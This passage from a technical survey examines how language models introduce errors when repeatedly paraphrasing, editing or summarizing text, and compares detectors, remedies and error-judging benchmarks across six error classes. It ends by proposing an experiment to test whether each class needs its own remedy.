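where *Tᵢ* is the text after round *i*, and *d* is the number of characters that have to change to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If every version were identical to the one two rounds earlier, τ would be 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, so its versions differed from those two rounds earlier by 19 percent on average.

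A cycle of two makes sense because a paraphrase has to differ from its source. If A is the most probable rewording of B, and B the most probable rewording of A, the model alternates between them. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and asked for wording different from both versions, the cycle grew to three. Switching between four models did not break the cycle, so different models evidently tend to produce similar wording. This is another reason not to treat shared wording as proof that one text descends from another.

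In each round, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, which encouraged convergence. Choosing one at random instead weakened the cycle. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models (2026)* likewise found that with random sampling, some chains of paraphrases entered short cycles while others kept drifting.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found that texts also tended to converge on particular levels of properties such as toxicity and length, more strongly for toxicity than for length. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), texts changed quickly at first and then stabilized. They became more moderate and lost signs of how certain a claim was, and their emotional language became milder, especially when it expressed moral anger and similar negative feelings. Basic structural elements survived better. We would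 expect these changes if each rewrite replaced unusual wording or smoothed the text a little further.

A text's facts can keep changing across rewrites even when its wording stays familiar. Once a rewrite has lost the connection between the car and its value, many plausible stories can replace the original, all in the model's usual style. A text that has settled into a cycle may still contain every error from the earlier rounds.

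A researcher could measure how much of the drift is random and how much is shared by starting many independent chains from the same source and comparing the embeddings of the final texts. If each chain drifted in its own random direction, the final texts would be about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the source (√2, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles). A ratio well below that would mean the chains share a direction. The revisions of student essays on self-driving cars all shifted in a similar way, which suggests the ratio would be lower.

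### Comparing with the original

If a checker compares each version only with the one before, small changes can pass every time. For example, "may have come from the conduit" becomes "probably came from the conduit", and then "came from the conduit". A checker that tolerates slight changes in certainty could accept both steps, but it would reject a direct change from the first version to the last. If 20 edits each preserve 99 percent of a document, each passes a threshold of 98 percent, but only about 82 percent of the original may be left (0.99^20).

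The checker should therefore compare every version with the original. It also needs a list of the changes the user asked for, so that it doesn't flag them as errors. Any difference that doesn't result from a requested change is a possible corruption.

A user can also rewrite from the original each time. Someone who wants a report in plainer language, half as long and in the past tense could ask for all three changes at once instead of editing the result three times. The model then has no earlier errors to copy, but its task is harder. In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5.2's average score for a single round trip fell from 94.0 when the edit involved one kind of operation, such as sorting, to 82.6 when it involved five. That is still better than its 74.4 after five ordinary round trips, though the edits and conditions differed.

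### Editing only the affected passage

When a model rewrites a whole document to change one sentence, it can introduce errors into every other sentence. Suppose a model writes each token correctly with a probability of 0.9999, and a user makes 20 changes of 40 tokens each to a document of 4,000 tokens. If the model regenerates the document for each change, it writes 80,000 tokens, and the chance of no error is about 0.03 percent. If it writes only the replacements, it writes 800 tokens, and the chance is 92 percent. Real errors are not independent, but regenerating the document still means writing 100 times as many tokens, each of which could be wrong.

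*PatchWrite (2026)* edits scientific papers that a model has drafted by replacing individual lines instead of regenerating a whole section. If a proposed edit is invalid or too long, it rewrites the whole section. A system like this should record when that happens so that someone can check the section.

Local editing can leave a document inconsistent. If a user corrects Ida's result from two of nine samples to seven of nine, a later remark that most of the samples were clean becomes false. *EditPropBench (2026)* tests whether models find such dependent claims in scientific manuscripts. The best of five systems missed about 30 percent of the hardest ones, which don't repeat the changed fact directly.

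*LEDGER (2026)* tries to find affected passages with a graph of how parts of a document depend on each other. *What Else Needs Fixing? (2026)* suggests that the model should list every further change it proposes and apply only those the user approves. The paper doesn't test this approach, but it would let the model search the whole document without giving it permission to rewrite everything.

### Keeping earlier versions

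Software can save every version together with the instruction that produced it. If the twentieth version contains a wrong date, the user can check the tenth. If the date is already wrong there, the error arose in the first ten edits; if not, it arose in the last ten. Halving the range each time identifies the edit responsible in at most five checks. This works only if the error stays recognizable once it has appeared. It would work for the wrong year, but less well for the lorry driver's fine, which changed several times.

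Since most of the loss in DELEGATE-52 came from a few large failures, a simple check after each edit could catch many of these failures early. For example, splitting a ledger by category should not change the number of entries or the sum of the amounts. Comparing the counts catches deleted entries, and comparing the sums catches most altered amounts, though neither catches an expense in the wrong category. When a check fails, it is safer to repeat the edit from the last good version, because a model that has only the damaged version would have to guess what the missing entries were.

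## Whether each class has its own detection method and remedy

If different classes of error need different checks, a user can't tell from a single faithfulness score what to fix. *CHI* (2026), which proposes measuring several kinds of error separately, compares a summary that has three wrong names with one that has three wrong numbers. Most existing measures would score both the same, though the errors need different corrections.

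The table lists the main detectors and remedies. M (measured) means an experiment found the method at least partly effective against errors of that class. P (plausible) means nobody has measured whether the method is effective against them, but the way it works gives a reason to expect that it is. A dash (unsupported) means there is neither a measurement nor a good reason to expect the method to work, or that it did little better than guessing.

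| Method | Losing the place | Leaving out | Replacing the unfamiliar | Adding | Wrong connections | Strengthening or smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detectors* | | | | | | |
| Alignment with the source | M | P | P | P | P | P |
| List of required facts | P | M | P | – | P | – |
| Word probabilities without the source | – | – | P | – | – | P |
| Claim-by-claim check or model judge | P | – | P | M | M | M |
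| Records of who did what | P | – | – | – | P | – |
| Comparison of scope and certainty | – | – | – | – | – | M |
| *Remedies* | | | | | | |
| Output limited to the source's own text | P | M | M | M | P | P |
| Copying by position | M | – | – | – | – | – |
| Context-aware decoding | – | – | M | P | – | – |
| Required facts named in the prompt | P | M | – | – | – | – |
| Writing from quoted evidence | – | – | P | M | – | – |
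| Table of events before writing | – | – | – | – | P | – |
| Instruction to keep the level of certainty | – | – | – | – | – | M |

Every measured remedy except limiting the output to the source's own text has an M in only one column. This pattern mostly reflects what researchers chose to measure, so it is not strong evidence for separate classes. For instance, the tests of context-aware decoding did not count swapped names or lost hedges separately.

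Strengthening most clearly needs its own detection method and remedy, because general instructions about accuracy left most of the bias towards stronger claims in place. Leaving out also needs its own detection method, because claim-level checks start from the output and so miss facts that were omitted. Its remedy is to name the required facts, which does little to prevent the other classes of error.

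Alignment and copying by position are methods specific to losing the place, but they work only for copying. The table leaves out CopyGen because nobody has counted which classes of error it prevented. Context-aware decoding is a specific remedy for replacing the unfamiliar. The detector for this class is untested and might also flag lost hedges, since the bolder wording is often more probable.

The claim-level check that detects additions also rejects altered and misattributed facts, so it is not specific to additions. Having the model write from quoted evidence is a more specific remedy, because the model can still combine two accurate quotations wrongly. The case for treating wrong connections separately is the weakest, because general judges detect many of them and nobody has measured a remedy for them in summaries.

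When the wording must not change at all, restricting which characters the model can output can prevent every class of error. *Efficiently Building a Domain-Specific Large Language Model from Scratch* (2025) asked models to add punctuation to 200 passages of classical Chinese. GPT-4 altered the text in 11 percent of its outputs, and a specialized model called Xunzi did so in 20.5 percent. The paper's own model made no such errors, because its decoding allowed only the original vocabulary and punctuation marks. To rule out skipped text as well, a program should allow only the next character of the source or a punctuation mark at each step, rather than any character in the source.

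### Detector accuracy by type of error

Ramnath and colleagues had four model judges check their conversation summaries for each type of error separately. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of flawed summaries a judge flagged and the percentage of sound ones it passed, so guessing would give 50%.

| Error | Nearest class | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
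|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed turn | Leaving out | 82.9 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 54.8 |
| Turns in the wrong order | Wrong connections | 78.4 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Wrong speaker | Wrong connections | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
| Details wrongly linked | Wrong connections | 68.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Invented statement | Adding | 62.8 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
| Outside explanation | Adding | 72.9 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 63.5 |
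| Speaker's claim reported as fact | Strengthening | 78.0 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 57.4 |
| Changed meaning | Replacing or strengthening | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |

None of the judges detected changed meaning much better than chance. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges tolerated changes that the annotators did not. The category also includes exaggerations, questions turned into statements, misread idioms and swapped words (such as "tofu" for "mushroom"), so the result doesn't show whether replacements or strengthened claims are harder to detect.

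GPT-5 scored 83 percent on missed turns, whereas judges did poorly on clinical notes that lacked a fact. In the missed-turn test, the judge went through the conversation and decided for each turn whether the summary mentioned it, which is a coverage check. A missing turn is also easier to notice than a missing detail.

Giving the judges a finer list of error types helped only a little when they had to detect any kind of hallucination. The simplest prompt defined hallucination as a contradiction or new information. Replacing that definition with the full list raised accuracy on whole summaries by 1.0 to 3.2 points for three judges and lowered it by 3.4 points for Llama. On single sentences, accuracy rose for all four judges, by 0.2 to 4.0 points.

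The accuracy of simpler detectors also depends on the type of error. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) tests a fast method that looks for unusual word statistics. On annotated news summaries, the method scored 0.94 at distinguishing errors in time expressions from sound text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did no better than chance on another set of summaries, in which most errors looked like ordinary paraphrases.

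General similarity measures have the same weakness. None that Laban and colleagues tried, not even ratings by GPT 5.4, explained more than 25 percent of the variance (a correlation of at most 0.5) in the scores of DELEGATE-52, their document-editing benchmark.

### Whether inserted errors predict natural ones

Researchers often test detectors on errors they have inserted themselves, so they know each error's location and type. *InFi-Check* has 519 manually checked examples of this kind. GPT-5 named the correct type for 64 percent of predicate errors, 42 percent of coreference errors and only 17 percent of reversed links between events. It also reported an error in 59 percent of the texts that had none. Its balanced accuracy over all categories was 49 percent, compared with 92 percent for the paper's best checker, which was trained on 15,660 examples made in the same way.

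Much of this lead seems to come from the checker's familiarity with the inserted errors. When a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, inserted the errors by the same procedure, the checker's accuracy fell from 92 to 82 percent, still far ahead of the general models. On the natural errors in FRANK, its lead shrank from 43 points to less than one, with the checker scoring 77.2 percent and GPT-5 scoring 76.5. The scoring on FRANK was simpler, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the others.

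*InFi-Check*'s types also cut across the six classes. Changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew" counts as a predicate error, although it strengthens the claim. High accuracy on predicate errors therefore doesn't show that a checker detects lost caution.

A detector trained on natural errors may not work elsewhere either. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) compared seven detectors on 6,461 outputs from six tasks, including summarization and translation. They scored most of the detectors with F1, here calculated over the words that a detector marked as unsupported. The table gives two detectors' results on three sets of summaries.

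| Summaries | Detector trained on RAGTruth | GPT-5 mini with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| FaithBench | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Older systems studied by Maynez and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The first detector learned from human annotations of real model outputs, but it was much better than GPT-5 mini only on the collection it was trained on. It had learned how common errors were in that collection, so it marked too few in the other two. Errors occurred in 96 percent of the training examples for another detector, PsiloQA, and it flagged far too much text wherever errors were rare. A detector trained on equal numbers of all six classes could likewise report the rare ones too often.

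GPT-5 mini found at least part of 75 percent of the 10,066 passages that annotators had marked. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 2,524 it had missed. It attributed 64 percent to annotator mistakes, and classed 14 percent as overgeneralizations, 11 percent as unsupported details and 7 percent as misattributions. Huang and Lane don't report how many of each type GPT-5 mini found, so overgeneralizations aren't necessarily the hardest type to detect.

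### Detecting errors when the source is lost

Someone who has only the finished text is in the position of an editor whose exemplar no longer exists. *Logion* looks for suspicious words in premodern Greek by calculating

ratio = P(word in the text) / P(most probable word that differs by at most one letter)

where both probabilities depend on the surrounding words. In "The nurse checks the dope before the infusion", a model might give "dope" a probability of 0.0001 and "dose" 0.4. The ratio is 0.00025, so the program flags "dope". To test the method, the researchers changed a random letter in each of 615 passages, always producing another word that the author used. The altered word had the lowest ratio in its passage 90.5 percent of the time.

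Real errors proved much harder to detect. For *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek*, a specialist spent over 100 hours checking 1,000 suspicious words in the works of Michael Psellos, an eleventh-century Byzantine author, and could not firmly decide about 237 of them. The best detector, a newer method, ranked a real error above a correct word 75 percent of the time if the error came from digitization, 71 percent if it came from a printed edition, and 59 percent if it came from a scribe. Guessing would give 50 percent. The test was harder than *Logion*'s partly because most of the correct words also looked suspicious.

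Scribal errors are the oldest of the three, so readers have had centuries to correct the obvious ones, and those that remain tend to make sense. A language model's replacements make sense from the start, so a method that looks for improbable words will rarely flag them. *Logion* warns that scribal errors may tend towards easier readings and so make a text more probable.

Modern newspapers show a similar gap between artificial and real errors. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and inserted similar errors into other articles. Without reference material, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 52.0 percent on the inserted errors but only 16.9 percent on 147 real ones. Among the inserted errors, it was best at finding those that contradicted the surrounding text and fairly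 good at finding wrong units and magnitudes, such as a record body weight of 635 grams.

The corrections also suggest that people and models make different mistakes. In 49 of the 234 corrections, the journalist had chosen a character with the right sound but the wrong meaning, or had written a number with too many or too few digits or the wrong unit. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one such mistake among 620 wrong answers by models. The models were answering questions, not rewriting text, but the difference gives little reason to expect a checker designed for human mistakes to work well on theirs.

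Runaway repetition is the easiest error to find without the source. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that transcribe printed Greek editions, detects it from the output alone. Some omissions leave a contradiction, such as the word "four" before two names in Martianus Capella. But readers usually can't detect a lost "may" or a cleanly skipped clause without the source.

Repairing the text is riskier than flagging a problem. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026) notes that once the original is lost, any suggestion with the right grammar, content and length for a gap is a valid candidate. *Stoicheia* (2026), on restoring ancient Greek, warns that scholars may later cite a fluent suggestion as if it rested on evidence. *LAMB* (2026) describes a language model for Latin and the use of a second model to correct badly digitized texts. It acknowledges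 that the corrector shifts ambiguous wording towards its training data. The corrector can therefore replace an obvious error with a plausible one.

### Errors with several causes

A single error can have more than one cause, which is an objection to any classification by cause. If a summary says that Ida found no lead, the model may have lost its place at the repeated phrase, or it may have confused two people with similar tasks. Changing the source can show how much each cause contributes, which can't be determined from the sentence alone. The following figures are made up.

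| Version of the source | Summaries out of 1,000 that give Ida Tom's finding |
|---|---|
| Original | 60 |
| Repeated phrase reworded | 20 |
| Tom finds a crack in the cistern instead of no lead | 25 |
| Both changes | 5 |

Rewording the phrase prevents 40 errors and changing Tom's finding prevents 35, but making both changes prevents only 55. About 20 errors therefore needed both triggers. Assigning these to only one class makes no sense, and either remedy would prevent them.

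If instead either trigger is enough to cause an error, removing only one changes little, so each remedy looks useless until someone tries both together. The objection therefore rules out giving every individual error a single cause, but researchers can still measure how each trigger affects the error rate.

Detection is less affected, because a user wants to know that a sentence is wrong, whatever caused the error. When a sentence contains several separate errors, *InFi-Check* suggests correcting the most prominent one first and then checking the sentence again.

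### Disagreement between annotators

Error counts for six classes may mean little if people can't agree on what counts as an error. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, had three people judge each item. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.58 on whether a sentence was faithful and 0.79 on whether a summary contained a particular fact, so narrow questions evidently help people agree.

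People also overlook errors in summaries that are mostly right. *Averaging Bias* examined summaries that human annotators had labelled faithful but where five model judges had all flagged the same sentence. A reviewer checked a sample of 78 of these flags and confirmed 61.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had two people review disputed labels in two collections of news summaries. When GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 70 of 84 cases. But the reviewers had seen the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Min and colleagues rechecked labels from an older dataset whose annotators had seen a model's verdict, and 95 percent of the wrong labels matched that verdict.

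The effect of annotation mistakes on a comparison depends on their type. Suppose rewording a phrase reduces an error from 40 cases to 5, or by 88 percent. If annotators miss half of the errors in both versions, they count about 20 and 2.5, which is still an 88 percent reduction. If they instead find every error but also mark 10 correct outputs as errors in each version, they count 50 and 15, a reduction of only 70 percent. Random mistakes can therefore hide a difference between classes but are unlikely to create one, provided the annotators don't know which version they are judging.

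### A general checker or a better model

A single good checker would be simpler than six. In *InFi-Check*, GPT-5 had the best average score on six benchmarks that test only whether a statement is supported, without special training for them. Every extra detector also adds false alarms. If six detectors each independently flag 3 percent of faithful summaries by mistake, together they wrongly flag about 17 percent (1 − 0.97⁶).

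Better models may also reduce all the classes at once. Min and colleagues found that different language models make similar proportions of each type of factual error, and they expect improvements in faithfulness to carry over between models. They also found that models that summarize well tend to be better judges of summaries, though they tested only four judges.

But distinguishing error types seems to help even a general checker. *InFi-Check* trained a second version of its checker on the same examples with only two labels, "Hallucinated" and "No Error". This second version did worse than the one trained on separate types, both on the inserted errors and on FRANK, and its average on the six general benchmarks was also lower.

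Better models can also make a different mix of errors, as the shift from deleted to altered content in DELEGATE-52 suggests. A check that counts missing entries would become less useful as models improve, even though they do less damage overall.

Another general method is to generate several outputs and look for disagreements between them. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), this multiplies the computation needed for generation. It should work for errors that vary from run to run, but it will miss errors that appear in every output, such as dropping the same "may" each time.

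Exact copying doesn't require a separate method for each class, since ordinary software can prevent every class of error without distinguishing between them. For summaries, it is sensible to supplement a general checker with a list of required facts and a comparison of the certainty expressed in the source and the summary, because general checkers are weakest at finding omissions and changes in meaning. Nobody seems to have done the experiment that would show whether users also need separate remedies.

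### The missing experiment

The experiment would change one trigger at a time and, separately, apply one remedy at a time. It would count errors of all six classes in every condition.

| Class | Change to the source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the place | Reword one of two repeated phrases | Position encoding that makes counting easier |
| Leaving out | Make the main point depend on the detail | Name the detail as required |
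| Replacing the unfamiliar | Use a common word instead of a rare one | Context-aware decoding |
| Adding | Explain a name that had no explanation | Write from quoted evidence |
| Wrong connections | Make two people's findings dissimilar | Fill in a table of events first |
| Strengthening or smoothing | Change "may have" to "nobody knows whether" | Instruct the model to keep the level of certainty |

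Adding a baseline with the unchanged source and no remedy brings the total to 13 conditions. The researcher should run them separately for copying, paraphrasing and summarizing, because it is rarely possible to tell from a summary where a model lost its place, and a model has few chances to misconnect facts when copying. The model must be open, because context-aware decoding requires access to its logits. Testing the position encoding requires two models that differ only in their position encoding.

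Each source should contain all six triggers in different places. The parish paragraph would be a poor source because its repeated phrase and its two similar people are in the same two sentences. Changing Tom's task from testing the water to repairing the roof would remove both triggers at once. Keeping the triggers apart also makes errors easier to count, since the researcher knows in advance where each class is most likely to occur. Annotators still have to read the rest of the output, because a remedy may cause errors elsewhere.

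Suppose an error occurs in 4 percent of outputs and a remedy halves that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researcher needs about 1,140 outputs in each condition. With 1,200 different sources, the 13 conditions require 15,600 outputs for each task. Comparing 12 conditions with the baseline on six error rates requires 72 tests, and at the 5 percent level three or four would appear significant by chance. A stricter threshold would avoid this but requires more outputs.

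Counting errors in all six classes matters even to someone who cares about only one, because a remedy can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Context-aware decoding, for example, cut correct answers short. If a hypothetical remedy lowered additions from 40 to 10 per 1,000 outputs but raised omissions from 50 to 90, the summaries would be worse overall unless additions were sufficiently more harmful than omissions.

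The rule for recognizing a mechanism also applies to remedies. A class needs its own remedy if that remedy lowers that class's error rate by a clearly larger percentage than the other classes' rates. A remedy that lowers all six rates by about the same percentage is general, and users could try it first for any kind of error.
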